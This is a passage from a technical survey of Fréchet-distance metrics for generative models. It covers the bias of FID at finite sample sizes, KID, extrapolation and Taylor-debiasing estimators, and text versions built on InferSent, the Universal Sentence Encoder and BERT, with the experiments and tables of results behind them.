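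They then built an example with FID's 2,048 dimensions. To imitate Inception's non-negative features, they drew vectors from normal distributions and replaced every negative number with zero, which they found to be a reasonably good description of the real features. Before this clipping, the three distributions were as follows:

- The reference has independent coordinates with mean 1 and variance 1.
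- Model A has independent coordinates with variance 1 but the wrong mean, 0.
- Model B has the right mean, 1, but the covariance $0.8\,S + 0.2\,I$. Here $S = \frac{4}{d}CC^{\top}$, and $C$ is a square matrix of random normal numbers. Its coordinates are correlated and have a variance of about 3.4.

They could calculate the true distances exactly, and they assumed unlimited samples from the reference.

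| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True distance | 1123.0 | 1114.8 |
| Average score, 50,000 samples | 1133.7 | 1136.2 |
| Average score, 100,000 samples | 1128.0 | 1126.4 |

Model B is closer to the reference than Model A, but with 50,000 samples it scored worse in all 100 repetitions. With 100,000 samples it scored better every time. After clipping, Model A's variance is about 0.34 and the reference's about 0.75, so the formula for unequal variances gives Model A a bias of about half of 21, or 10.6. The measured bias is 10.7. Model B varies more, and its bias is 21.4.

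Repeating the measurement and reporting error bars wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the standard deviations at 50,000 samples were only 0.2 and 0.5. The example is artificial, though, with both distances above 1,100 and less than 1% apart. It shows that a consistent wrong ranking is possible, but not how often one occurs among real generators.

Bińkowski and colleagues prove that no estimator of the distance is unbiased for all distributions. Suppose each sample comes from distribution $P_1$ with probability $\alpha$ and from $P_0$ otherwise. The expected value of any estimator that uses $n$ samples is then a polynomial in $\alpha$ of degree at most $n$, because the probability of each way of dividing the samples between $P_0$ and $P_1$ is a polynomial in $\alpha$. For the estimator to be unbiased, this polynomial would have to equal the true distance for every $\alpha$.

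But the true distance isn't a polynomial in $\alpha$. If $P_0$ and $P_1$ are normal distributions with means 0 and 2 and variance 1, the mixture has variance $1 + 4\alpha(1-\alpha)$, and the distance contains the square root of this variance. The proof relies on mixtures, so it doesn't rule out an estimator that is unbiased when all the data are exactly normal. It also doesn't rule out an estimator with a very small bias.

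### KID, a distance without the bias

Bińkowski and colleagues proposed to replace the Fréchet distance with another one, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which does have an unbiased estimator. It starts from a kernel, a function $k(x, y)$ that measures how similar two feature vectors are. The squared MMD is the average similarity between two generated items, plus the average similarity between two real items, minus twice the average similarity between a generated item and a real one. If the two distributions are equal, the three averages are equal and the result is 0. For $m$ generated vectors $x_i$ and $n$ real vectors $y_j$, the estimator is

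$$\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} k(x_i, x_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} k(y_i, y_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, y_j).$$

The sums leave out each item's similarity to itself. Every remaining term compares two independent items, so its expected value equals the value in the definition for any sample size. The Fréchet distance has no unbiased estimator because it takes a square root after averaging.

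A kernel can also be written as the dot product of two longer vectors. *A Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition of Kernel Scores for Generative Models* (2023) uses this to explain the squared MMD as a squared straight-line distance in the space of those longer vectors. With the simplest kernel, $k(x,y) = xy$ for single numbers, the squared MMD is the squared gap between the two means. If the generated numbers are 1 and 3 and the real ones are 2 and 4, the unbiased estimator gives 3 + 8 − 12 = −1. The squared gap between the sample means is 1, and the estimator subtracts 1 for each mean's sampling error. A true squared distance cannot be negative, but an unbiased estimate of it sometimes must be, because the estimates have to average 0 when the distributions are equal.

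The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) is the squared MMD between Inception features with the kernel

$$k(x, y) = \Big(\frac{x^{\top}y}{d} + 1\Big)^3.$$

Multiplying out the cube gives products of up to three features, so KID compares third moments as well as means and covariances. KID doesn't fit a Gaussian, which suits Inception's features because about 2% of their components are exactly zero. With 2,000 images, KID between CIFAR-10's training and test photographs was already essentially 0, while FID was still large. When Bińkowski and colleagues repeated the 2017 damaged-photograph experiment on CelebA and CIFAR-10, KID behaved much like FID as the damage increased.

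The number of image pairs grows with the square of the number of images, so Bińkowski and colleagues recommend computing KID on small subsets and averaging. They used 100 subsets of 1,000 images. They also trained eight GANs on LSUN's bedroom photographs, and FID and KID ranked them in the same order. The GANs' FID scores ranged from 32 to 293, and the real test photographs scored 2.5, so the bias was small compared with the gaps between models.

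Chong and Forsyth wrote in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (2019) that few researchers had adopted KID, probably because its results vary more from sample to sample. KID has since become common, and newer scores follow the same approach. CMMD (2024) is a variant that uses features from another image network. *M3-Score* (2026), a method for radiology images, scales each feature vector to length 1 and uses an MMD with a bell-shaped kernel at several widths. It also replaces negative estimates with 0, which reintroduces a small upward bias when the true distance is close to 0.

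### Extrapolating to infinitely many samples

Chong and Forsyth kept the Fréchet distance and tried to remove its bias. They start from a general fact about estimates. Suppose a score is a smooth function $G$ of an average $I$, and that $N$ samples give $I$ with a random error $\xi$. Then

$$G(I + \xi) \approx G(I) + \xi\, G'(I) + \tfrac{1}{2}\xi^2\, G''(I).$$

The error $\xi$ averages 0, so the middle term does too. The average of $\xi^2$ is proportional to $1/N$, so the last term leaves a bias of about $K/N$. $K$ depends on how much the generator's features vary, so it can differ between generators.

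Chong and Forsyth plotted FID against $1/N$ for several GANs and found nearly straight lines with very different slopes. Those GANs were trained on different datasets, so the slopes alone don't prove that comparing generators on the same dataset would go wrong. They also trained two DCGANs with identical architecture and found that their lines cross, so which generator scores better depends on the number of samples. They conclude that nobody should compare generators at a fixed number of samples.

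Their remedy, FID∞, estimates where the line would end with infinitely many samples:

1. Generate 50,000 images and compute their feature vectors once.
2. Choose 15 subset sizes, evenly spaced from 5,000 to 50,000.
3. For each size, shuffle the feature vectors, take that many from the front, and compute FID.
4. Fit a straight line to the 15 scores as a function of $1/N$, and read off its value at $1/N = 0$.

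Two subset sizes are enough to show why this works. Suppose the score from $n$ samples is on average $F + a/n$, where $F$ is the true distance and $a$ is unknown. Split $N$ samples into one set of $2N/3$ and another of $N/3$, and compute

$$2\cdot\text{score}\Big(\frac{2N}{3}\Big) - \text{score}\Big(\frac{N}{3}\Big) = 2F + \frac{3a}{N} - F - \frac{3a}{N} = F.$$

The unknown $a$ cancels. In the $N(0, I)$ example with 60,000 samples, the larger set scores about 26.3 and the smaller one about 52.6, and $2 \times 26.3 - 52.6 = 0$. The ordinary score from all 60,000 samples would be 17.5. The bias also has a smaller term in $1/n^2$ that doesn't cancel, which leaves a result of about −0.34 in this example.

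Chong and Forsyth couldn't check FID∞ against the truth, so they tested the extrapolation by using 50,000 images to predict the score at 100,000, then computing that score directly. The predictions were very close for all the GANs, with 50 runs each. Spacing the subset sizes evenly in $1/N$ worked less well because it puts most of the points at small sizes, where the scores are noisy.

They also replaced the random inputs to the generator with Sobol sequences, which spread points more evenly than random sampling does. The standard deviation of FID at 50,000 images fell from 0.058 to 0.044 for DCGAN and from 0.041 to 0.035 for StyleGAN, a GAN for high-resolution faces. The average scores barely moved, so nearly all of the correction comes from the extrapolation.

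*ArtFID* (2022), a score for programs that repaint a photograph in the style of an artwork, adopted the extrapolation in place of ordinary FID. This version performed slightly better than the one that used the biased FID.

### How fast any estimator can improve

Chong and Forsyth supported their method with experiments and a general argument about smooth functions. In October 2026 Chen and colleagues worked out how the error of each estimator depends on the numbers of samples $n$ and features $d$. They assume the feature vectors are Gaussian and the reference mean and covariance are known exactly. They also fix the scale so that no direction has a variance above 1 and the two means are at most 1 apart.

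Treating the reference as known is close to practice, since researchers usually download fixed statistics for a large dataset, but the Gaussian assumption is not realistic. Chen and colleagues describe the 2018 example with the wrong ranking as exactly Gaussian, although its vectors were clipped at zero.

The table leaves out constant factors. In each sum, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is the random error and the other term is the bias.

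| Estimator | Error with $n$ samples | Samples needed for a fixed error as $d$ grows |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | $\sqrt{d/n} + d^2/n$ | $d^2$ |
| FID∞ | $\sqrt{d/n} + d^3/n^2$ | $d^{3/2}$ |
| Extrapolation of order $k$ | $\sqrt{d/n} + d^{k+2}/n^{k+1}$ | $d^{(k+2)/(k+1)}$ |
| Relative Taylor Debiasing | $\sqrt{d/n}$ | $d$ |
| Best possible | $\sqrt{d/n}$ | $d$ |

For 2,048 features and 50,000 samples, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is about 0.2. The bias term is about 84 for the plug-in estimator, 3.4 for FID∞ and 0.14 for extrapolation of order 2. These values omit constants, so they don't predict errors, but they show why most of the gain should come from the first two corrections.

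**Higher-order extrapolation** removes the terms in $1/n^2$, $1/n^3$ and so on, in the same way that FID∞ removes the term in $1/n$. For order 2 we need at least three subset sizes. With sets of $N/6$, $N/3$ and $N/2$ samples, the combination

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{score}(N/6) - 4\,\text{score}(N/3) + \tfrac{9}{2}\,\text{score}(N/2)$$

cancels both $1/n$ and $1/n^2$. The large weights of opposite sign amplify the random errors in the scores, so going to ever higher orders eventually makes the result worse. Chen and colleagues reduce this effect by using more than the minimum number of sizes and giving the larger, steadier subsets more weight in the fit. They call this version VALE, for variance-aware linear extrapolation.

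**Relative Taylor Debiasing** (RTD) targets the source of the bias instead of cancelling the bias afterwards. The idea is similar to estimating the square of an unknown mean. Squaring the sample mean gives a result that is too high on average, because the sampling error is multiplied by itself. If we instead split the samples in two and multiply the means of the two halves, the errors are independent and the result is exactly right on average.

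RTD does this for the matrix square root. It uses some of the samples to make a rough estimate, called the pilot, of the generator's covariance. It then writes the Fréchet distance as a series in the pilot's error, where the term of degree $k$ contains that error $k$ times. For each term, it splits the other samples into $k$ separate batches and uses a different batch for each factor. It stops after about seven terms for FID's 2,048 features at 50,000 samples. Chen and colleagues found this strategy in conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, a language model. Multiplying estimates from independent batches removes the bias whether or not the data are Gaussian, but the error rate in the table depends on the Gaussian assumption.

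No estimator can do better than RTD by more than a constant factor. To prove this, Chen and colleagues compare two generators whose features have variance $\frac{1}{2}$ and $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{4\varepsilon}{d}$ in every direction. These tiny differences add up over $d$ directions, so the generators' distances from the reference differ by more than $2\varepsilon$. Any method that estimates the distance to within $\varepsilon$ could therefore tell the two generators apart. With fewer than $d/(128\varepsilon^2)$ samples, the two sets of data are too similar for any method to do so reliably.

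Chen and colleagues showed the limits of FID∞ with artificial data in 5,000 dimensions, where the true distance was 5. With 100,000 samples, the plug-in estimator gave 37.9 and FID∞ gave −9.1. The curve of scores bends upward as $1/n$ grows, so extrapolating with a straight line gives too low a value, in this case a negative one, which is impossible for a squared distance. Extrapolation of order 2 gave 6.9, order 3 gave 4.8, and RTD gave 4.9. The standard deviation of the plug-in estimator over 50 repetitions was 0.014, although its error was almost 33.

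### Tests on seven image generators

Chen and colleagues also tested the estimators on seven image generators trained on ImageNet: three versions of the GAN StyleGAN-XL, two diffusion models, and two autoregressive models, which build an image step by step from coarse to fine. They generated 550,000 images with each and computed features with Inception (2,048 features), DINOv2 (1,024), which was trained on images without labels, and CLIP (768), which was trained to match images with captions.

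The true distances for these generators are unknown, so Chen and colleagues estimated reference values from 300,000 images per generator and tested each estimator on five separate blocks of 50,000. They computed three sets of reference values, using the plug-in estimator, FID∞ and RTD. On Inception features, the FID∞ and RTD references differed by 0.01 on average, while the plug-in reference was still about 0.12 higher than RTD's, even with 300,000 images. The table gives the typical error with 50,000 images, averaged over the seven generators, with RTD as the reference.

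| Estimator | Inception | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 0.629 | 6.943 | 0.226 |
| FID∞ | 0.135 | 1.582 | 0.065 |
| VALE, order 2 | 0.105 | 1.257 | 0.066 |
| RTD | 0.079 | 1.357 | 0.055 |

All the corrections remove most of the error, and the improvement from the plug-in estimator to FID∞ is much larger than any later one. Using RTD as the stand-in could favour RTD, but on Inception features RTD also had the smallest error with the other two stand-ins. On CLIP features, the corrected estimators differ by less than the variation between generators. Chen and colleagues chose VALE's settings using other images from the same seven generators, so VALE may do slightly worse on a new generator.

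The errors of 0.6 matter more now than they would have in 2017, when good scores were around 10. The diffusion model DDO/EDM2-S has a published FID of 0.97, but its RTD value from 300,000 images is 0.33. Adding the average plug-in error of 0.63 to the RTD value gives 0.96, so about two thirds of the published score is probably bias. The same calculation gives a result within 0.1 of the published FID for six of the seven generators. The exception is the smallest StyleGAN-XL, whose published score of 1.51 is below its RTD value of 1.94, which suggests that the set-ups differed.

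The bias barely affected rankings here because the plug-in error at 50,000 images, 0.63 on average, varied by only about 0.03 between generators. At each of the three image sizes, the generators ranked the same by published score and by RTD value. Chong and Forsyth's advice never to compare at a fixed sample size is therefore too strict for generators like these, unless their scores are within about 0.1 of each other. A shared sample size is still essential because the average plug-in error rises to 3.59 at 10,000 images.

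Chen and colleagues also measured how the corrected estimators cope with fewer images. The table gives the errors on Inception features.

| Images | Plug-in | FID∞ | VALE, order 2 | RTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.588 | 0.211 | 0.137 | 101.592 |
| 20,000 | 1.724 | 0.159 | 0.107 | 0.490 |
| 30,000 | 1.107 | 0.144 | 0.108 | 0.149 |
| 50,000 | 0.629 | 0.135 | 0.105 | 0.079 |

With 10,000 images, VALE of order 2 is about as accurate as FID∞ with 50,000. RTD fails badly with 10,000 images because it uses 60% of them for the pilot, and 6,000 samples are too few to estimate a covariance matrix in 2,048 dimensions. With Gaussian data, the pilot would underestimate the variance almost sixfold in the worst direction, and the terms of the series would grow instead of shrinking. Chen and colleagues recommend RTD when 50,000 images are available and VALE of order 2 when images are scarce. Once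 the features exist, each estimator takes two seconds or less on their hardware, so generating the images takes nearly all the time.

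## 2018 and 2019: from images to sentence embeddings

In *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, Heusel and colleagues wrote that FID "only works for images", so they judged their text generator by its character sequences instead. In 2017, no sentence encoder was as widely accepted for text as Inception was for images. New encoders were appearing quickly, and within a year researchers at Google had used one to compute the Fréchet distance for text.

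### What n-grams and language models miss

In 2018, researchers usually scored text generators by counting n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures what share of a sentence's n-grams also occur in reference texts. BLEU-4 combines the results for sequences of one to four words. In translation, the references are a few correct translations of the same sentence. Freely generated text has no such references, so researchers used the whole test set instead.

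This has two drawbacks. First, a generator that keeps repeating one good sentence gets a high BLEU score, so researchers added Self-BLEU, which compares generated sentences with each other and is high when they are alike. Second, BLEU only checks a few neighbouring words at a time. *Training Language GANs from Scratch* (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca et al., 2019) demonstrated this with a 5-gram model, which picks each word using counts of what followed the preceding words in its training text. The model scored 20.67 on BLEU-5, almost the same as real training sentences (20.73), though one of its sentences contained the words "test site will boost powerful published on the question".

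A second family of scores uses a language model, a network that estimates the probability of each next word given the words before it. There are two ways to do this:

- The LM score trains the language model on real text and measures how improbable it finds the generated sentences. A generator that repeats a few very likely sentences does well.
- The reverse LM score trains a new language model on generated sentences and measures how improbable it finds real text. This does detect missing variety, but it requires training a network for every generator, and the result depends on that network too.

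In both cases a lower score is better, at least down to the level of real text.

The Fréchet distance promised to combine quality and variety in one number without training anything.

### Autoencoders scored with InferSent

*Eval all, trust a few, do wrong to none* (Cífka, Alfonseca and colleagues, April 2018) introduced the first version for text, the Fréchet InferSent Distance, abbreviated to FID like the image score. Its feature vectors came from InferSent, a sentence encoder described in *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data* (2017). InferSent reads a sentence once in each direction, joins the two readings at every word into one vector of 4,096 numbers, and then combines these vectors into one by max pooling. Cífka and colleagues chose InferSent because it did well on many sentence tasks and did not depend much on the subject of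 the text.

They used the score to compare autoencoders, which have one network that compresses a sentence into a short code and another that rebuilds the sentence from it. An autoencoder generates a new sentence by decoding a random code. This works only if the codes of real sentences fill the space that the random codes come from, and the models differ in how they achieve that. A variational autoencoder (VAE) spreads each sentence over a region of the space, and the "spherical" models place all codes on a sphere and add noise to them during training. The adversarial versions also train a classifier to tell real sentences' codes from random ones.

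All models learned from 200,000 one-sentence news summaries. For the Fréchet distance, Cífka and colleagues compared 10,000 generated sentences with 10,000 test sentences. For the human ratings, three people judged the fluency of each of 200 sentences per model on a scale from 1 to 5. The table lists the models that they rated, ordered by distance. (Cífka and colleagues use the word "reverse" for the score called the LM score here, and "forward" for the other.)

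| Model | LM score | Reverse LM score | Fréchet distance | Human fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real training sentences | 75.4 | 73.1 | 0.419 | 4.42 |
| Ordinary language model | 88.8 | 78.5 | 0.627 | 2.69 |
| VAE | 65.5 | 79.8 | 0.656 | 3.46 |
| Spherical, adversarial, less noise | 82.3 | 74.0 | 0.662 | 2.61 |
| Spherical, adversarial, more noise | 66.7 | 76.3 | 0.663 | 2.83 |
| Spherical, not adversarial, more noise | 68.0 | 75.8 | 0.664 | 3.07 |
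| ARAE, adjusted settings | 94.5 | 80.5 | 0.787 | 1.68 |
| Spherical, not adversarial, fading noise | 117.9 | 79.6 | 0.875 | 1.85 |
| ARAE, default settings | 73.4 | 99.7 | 0.886 | 2.08 |
| Gaussian codes, adversarial | 116.2 | 88.5 | 1.143 | 1.53 |

ARAE is an autoencoder that learns where to draw its random codes from instead of using a fixed distribution.

The distance matches the raters' judgments about which models are bad. Over the nine models, the rank correlation between the two (1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones) is 0.73. But nearly all of the agreement comes from the gap between the first five models and the last four. Among the first five, the rank correlation is −0.2. The ordinary language model had the best distance, but the raters preferred three of the autoencoders to it.

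Those five models also differ by less than 0.04, which is small compared with the sample-size bias. Training and test sentences come from the same collection, so their true distance should be close to 0. Their score of 0.419, about two thirds of the best models' scores, is therefore probably almost all bias, which is large with 10,000 sentences in 4,096 dimensions.

The VAE had the best distance of all the autoencoders, despite signs that its output had too little variety. Its sentences were more probable than real ones under the language model trained on real text (an LM score of 65.5 against 75.4), which Cífka and colleagues read as a clear sign of mode collapse, the tendency to produce only a few kinds of output. A generator with less variety also has a smaller bias, so the VAE's lead of 0.007 over the plain spherical model may not be real. The distance was higher when the collapse was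 worse. A second VAE, trained with less word dropout (a method that hides random words from the decoder), had an even better LM score of 59.6, but its reverse LM score was 112.2 and its distance 1.244.

Cífka and colleagues concluded that no model was best at everything and that the VAE was strongest at generating sentences, though it collapsed and reconstructed them poorly. They would not have reached that conclusion from the Fréchet distance alone.

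### Dropped topics, missing words and shuffled words

Two months later Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly (2018), in *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation*, tested the distance before using it. They also used InferSent, but called the score just the Fréchet distance because they expected better encoders to replace InferSent. Severyn had also worked on the autoencoder paper.

Their tests resemble those with damaged photographs in 2017. They took real sentences from MultiNLI, a collection that labels each sentence with its source type, such as fiction, and damaged the set in three ways:

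| Damage | BLEU | Fréchet distance | Reverse LM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only some of the topics | Misses it | Rises sharply | Rises |
| Delete random words | Reacts little | Rises a lot when many words are missing | Rises |
| Swap random words within a sentence | Reacts more than the distance | Reacts little | Rises |

The first row is the strongest argument for the distance. Every sentence in that test is real and well formed, so only a score computed over the whole set can show that fiction, for example, is missing. Self-BLEU, which was designed to measure variety, also did not detect the gap, because sentences about a single topic can still use many different word sequences.

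The last row shows the main weakness, which Semeniuta and colleagues attribute to InferSent's max pooling. Max pooling takes the largest value in each coordinate, so the order of the word vectors doesn't affect the result. Shuffling still has some effect because each of InferSent's word vectors depends on the neighbouring words. A reader notices a shuffled sentence immediately, and its BLEU score falls because most of the longer n-grams are gone.

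They also trained three language models of different sizes and scored them repeatedly during training. Larger models predict text better, and the Fréchet distance generally ranked the three models in that order, as did both language-model scores. The reverse LM score was usually the most sensitive of the three metrics, but computing it for every setting they wanted to try took too long, so they tuned their models with the Fréchet distance.

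Semeniuta and colleagues point out that the distance does not separate poor quality from poor variety, because both raise it, and that it does not detect copying. A generator that memorised the training set and replayed random sentences from it would score perfectly.

### Language GANs against ordinary language models

Applying GANs to text is difficult because the generator has to output discrete words. A tiny change in its weights usually changes no words, so the classifier's output gives no direction for improving the generator. Some GANs avoid this by passing blends of words to the classifier, and others use the classifier's output as a reward for reinforcement learning. Nearly all GANs of the second kind start from an ordinary language model and adjust it.

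In 2018 researchers typically reported such a GAN's best run and its BLEU score. Semeniuta and colleagues tried 100 settings for each kind of model, chose the one with the lowest Fréchet distance, and trained the model with that setting seven times from different random starting points. They used about 600,000 short sentences from SNLI, a collection similar to MultiNLI. Three people rated each of 200 sentences per model for grammar and clarity.

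| Generator | BLEU-4 (higher is better) | Fréchet distance | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language model | 0.204 | 0.273 | 3.37 |
| SeqGAN, reward for whole sentence | 0.225 | 0.316 | 3.49 |
| SeqGAN, reward from trial completions | 0.213 | 0.348 | 2.78 |
| LeakGAN, both states | 0.210 | 0.352 | 3.22 |
| SeqGAN, reward after every word | 0.192 | 0.364 | 3.27 |
| LeakGAN, generator's state only | 0.193 | 0.385 | 3.35 |
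| LeakGAN, classifier's state only | 0.219 | 0.400 | 2.47 |
| Conv-LSTM (word blends) | 0.197 | 1.464 | 1.40 |
| Conv-Deconv (word blends) | 0.080 | 1.810 | 1.88 |

SeqGAN and LeakGAN use reinforcement learning. The LeakGAN variants differ in whether the generator has access to the classifier's internal state. Human raters gave real sentences a rating of 4.27.

The Conv-LSTM row shows why Semeniuta and colleagues distrusted BLEU. Conv-LSTM's BLEU-4 is within 0.01 of the language model's, but one of its sentences contains the phrase "young woman woman woman", and raters scored Conv-LSTM lowest of all the generators. Its Fréchet distance is more than five times the language model's. Across all nine generators, the rank correlation with the human ratings is 0.80 for the Fréchet distance and 0.28 for BLEU-4.

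The distance and the raters still disagree about which model is best. The raters slightly preferred the first SeqGAN to the language model, though the difference is smaller than the variation between the GAN's seven runs. Semeniuta and colleagues explain that this GAN probably writes somewhat better sentences but covers less of the language, since its reverse LM score was worse (94.6 against 80.3). Raters can't notice the missing coverage because they see one sentence at a time. Semeniuta and colleagues concluded that no GAN was convincingly better than the language model. When they tuned the GANs for the lowest distance, the search tended to select the smallest learning rates, which leave the pretrained language model almost unchanged.

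### The claim that the encoder hardly matters

Semeniuta and colleagues also checked whether the results depended on InferSent by repeating the test with two versions of the Universal Sentence Encoder, a Google model that outputs 512 numbers per sentence. As *Universal Sentence Encoder* (2018) describes, the simpler version averages the vectors of all words and of all pairs of neighbouring words, and passes the average through a small network. The other version uses a Transformer, the type of network BERT is based on, then adds up the vectors at all word positions and divides the sum by the square root of the sentence's length.

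The three encoders gave comparable curves, which rose together as the text became more damaged. Semeniuta and colleagues wrote that this suggests the distance is robust to the choice of encoder, but the tests did not check whether the encoders would rank two similar generators in the same order. The encoders also share some weaknesses. For example, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same word average, so an encoder that uses averaging can tell them apart only by their word pairs.

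The size of the score depends on the encoder. Semeniuta and colleagues multiplied the Universal Sentence Encoder's distances by 10 to show them in the same chart as InferSent's.

Later papers repeated the claim with less caution. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues wrote in 2019 that Semeniuta's team had shown that the score is not sensitive to the encoder. Kim, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Collaborative Training of GANs in Continuous and Discrete Spaces for Text Generation*, justified their choice of encoder by saying that the metric is known to be robust, citing the 2019 paper. Within two years, a finding from one set of experiments with three encoders was treated as common knowledge, and researchers did not test it on a wide range of encoders until 2023.

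### The Fréchet Embedding Distance

De Masson d'Autume and colleagues, at DeepMind, wanted to train a language GAN from scratch, without starting from a language model. They replaced InferSent with the Universal Sentence Encoder and renamed the score the Fréchet Embedding Distance (FED) to make the change clear. They link to the averaging version of the encoder.

"Training Language GANs from Scratch" gave FED a larger role than the earlier papers had, using it to choose the final model. Each GAN, called ScratchGAN, was trained for at least 100,000 steps on either news sentences from a 2017 translation workshop or WikiText-103, a set of sentences from Wikipedia. Copies were saved every 1,000 steps, and the final model was the one with the lowest FED against validation data, real sentences not used for training. Each FED used 10,000 generated sentences on the news data and 7,869 on WikiText-103,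 the number of validation sentences available there.

FED tracked training well, falling from 0.54, when the generator wrote random words, to 0.034 and finally to 0.018. Over 50 runs with different random starting points, the average was 0.018 with a standard deviation of 0.0008. A simpler GAN without pretraining reached 0.084. But a low FED did not mean good sentences. One sentence from the generator at 0.018 begins "If Iran wins business you have to win". This fits the earlier finding that the distance detects wrong topics well but wrong word order poorly.

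ScratchGAN had a slightly better FED than an ordinary language model on both collections. However, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues selected the GAN by FED and the language model by perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts real text. Choosing the lowest of a hundred or more scores also makes the result slightly too good on average, which helped only the GAN. When Kim and colleagues compared the two on the news data with the same encoder, both scored 0.021. Human raters gave both an average of 3.157 out of 5.

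The order was reversed on perplexity, where ScratchGAN scored 154 on the news data and the language model 42. A perplexity of 42 means that, on average, the language model was as uncertain about the next word as if there were 42 equally likely choices.

### Sentence length

The team also found that FED depends on sentence length. For each length, they computed the FED between 10,000 real training sentences of exactly that length and 10,000 validation sentences of all lengths. FED was lowest for lengths near the average and rose for much shorter or longer sentences. They describe the dependence as small.

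Pooling probably contributes to this. Suppose that in some coordinate the vectors of different words vary independently with variance 1. The average over 10 words then has variance 0.1, and the average over 40 words has 0.025. The embeddings of short sentences are therefore more spread out than those of long ones, even if both are about the same things, and this difference increases the covariance term. Max pooling shifts the mean as sentences get longer, because the largest of 40 values is usually larger than the largest of 10. The Transformer version of the Universal Sentence Encoder divides the sum of the word vectors by the square root of the sentence length, to keep length from dominating the differences between short sentences. If the words are independent, this keeps the variance at 1, but if their vectors share a nonzero mean, the mean of the sentence embedding still grows with length.

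The experiment doesn't separate this effect from real differences in content. Six-word news sentences are often quotations, while 45-word sentences tend to report facts in detail. A set of only short sentences therefore differs from the validation set in more than length, and part of its higher FED may be correct. Whether sensitivity to length is a flaw also depends on the purpose. A generator that writes overly short sentences does fail to match the data, but length is a distraction if we want to know which of two generators makes more sense.

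De Masson d'Autume and colleagues treated sentence length as a distraction and made sure that the models they compared matched the data's distribution of lengths. Early versions of ScratchGAN produced too few short and long sentences. They fixed most of this by giving the classifier the position of each word, encoded as waves with different periods, so that it could penalise sentences of unusual length. The generator's sentences were still slightly shorter than those in the training data.

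### BERT features

Google researchers released BERT in late 2018. They trained it on far more text than InferSent, to predict hidden words and to judge whether one passage follows another. *Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models* (Montahaei, Alihosseini and Soleymani Baghshah, 2019) replaced InferSent with BERT and named the resulting metric the Fréchet BERT Distance (FBD). It used BERT's pooled output, which is the [CLS] vector after one more layer. BERT's designers trained that layer on the passage-matching task and meant it for classification.

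The printed formula for FBD takes the square root at the end, unlike the formula for FID. This doesn't change which of two generators scores better, but it changes the size of the gap between them. On COCO, a collection of image captions, a language model had an FBD of 1.971, RankGAN, a GAN that starts from a language model, had 3.574, and real training captions had 0.460. The squared distances for the two models would be about 3.9 and 12.8.

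That comparison also shows what FBD adds to n-gram scores. RankGAN had a better BLEU-4 than the language model (0.569 against 0.507), and its BLEU-2 of 0.927 was marginally higher than that of real captions. But its captions were more repetitive than real ones (Self-BLEU-4 of 0.583 against 0.489), and FBD took that into account.

Montahaei, Alihosseini and Soleymani Baghshah compared FBD with a more laborious method, in which they generated text from each model at many temperatures and plotted quality against variety. Temperature is a setting that makes a language model's choice of words more predictable when low and more random when high. The plots show whether one model is better than another at every temperature. FBD at the standard temperature almost always ranked the models in the same order as these curves. Across all models and temperatures, FBD and a new n-gram score from the same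 paper were also the two measures that correlated most with the likelihood of real text. The study used no human ratings, so it shows only that FBD agrees with other automatic scores.

### When the distance and the likelihood disagree

Later in 2019 the same three researchers introduced a GAN in which one network serves as both the generator and the classifier (Montahaei, Alihosseini and Soleymani Baghshah, 2019, *DGSAN*). The network gives an explicit probability for every sentence, so they could measure its likelihood, and this time FBD and likelihood gave conflicting results. The table has their scores on Amazon reviews. The second column is the negative log-likelihood of real test sentences, where lower is better. Backward BLEU uses the generated sentences as the reference for real ones, so it is low when a generator leaves out much of what people write.

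| Generator | Negative log-likelihood | FBD | BLEU-3 | Backward BLEU-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGSAN | 113.1 | 0.420 | 0.945 | 0.724 |
| Language model | 99.4 | 3.254 | 0.768 | 0.786 |
| VAE | not available | 2.579 | 0.773 | 0.787 |
| RankGAN | 127.4 | 6.511 | 0.773 | 0.669 |
| MaliGAN | 123.1 | 8.951 | 0.740 | 0.686 |
| SeqGAN | 141.9 | 9.668 | 0.807 | 0.681 |

The language model's FBD is almost eight times as high as DGSAN's, but DGSAN's log-likelihood is worse by 13.8 nats per sentence. The average review sentence has 28.9 words, so the difference is about 0.48 nats per word, which makes DGSAN's perplexity 1.6 times as high as the language model's.

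Several reasons are possible, and more than one may apply. Likelihood and sample quality are different properties, as the example of the image model mixed with noise showed. A language model's likelihood is also measured by predicting each word from the real words before it. When the model generates text, it predicts each word from the words it has already generated, so mistakes can build up without affecting the likelihood.

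DGSAN may also have given up variety for quality. Its BLEU-3 is far higher than the language model's and its backward BLEU-3 is lower, which fits this explanation. The likelihood falls sharply when a model assigns almost no probability to a real sentence, while missing variety affects FBD only through the mean and covariance. However, DGSAN was slightly ahead on backward BLEU for seven-word sequences, which is evidence against the explanation.

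A third possibility is that DGSAN memorised training sentences. A generator that reproduced many of them would have a very low FBD, a high BLEU score and a poor likelihood on new text. DGSAN's results fit that pattern but don't prove memorisation.

Every five passes through the training data, Montahaei's team computed each model's FBD on validation data, and they reported the version with the lowest. Their earlier paper had found FBD and likelihood to be closely correlated, but for that paper the team had stopped training according to BLEU or likelihood. Selecting by FBD favours versions with a low FBD, even if they have become worse in other ways.

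The results on COCO captions suggest that this happened. DGSAN beat the language model there on both FBD (1.949 against 3.209) and negative log-likelihood (73.6 against 99.5), even though the language model trains to minimise negative log-likelihood. An average caption in this dataset has 11.6 words from a vocabulary of 6,488, so a model that gave every word the same probability would score about 102, hardly worse than the language model. The language model had trained for up to 1,000 passes through only 10,000 captions, so the version with the best FBD had probably memorised them and become almost useless at predicting new ones.

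## 2021: two tests of the distance on text, with opposite results

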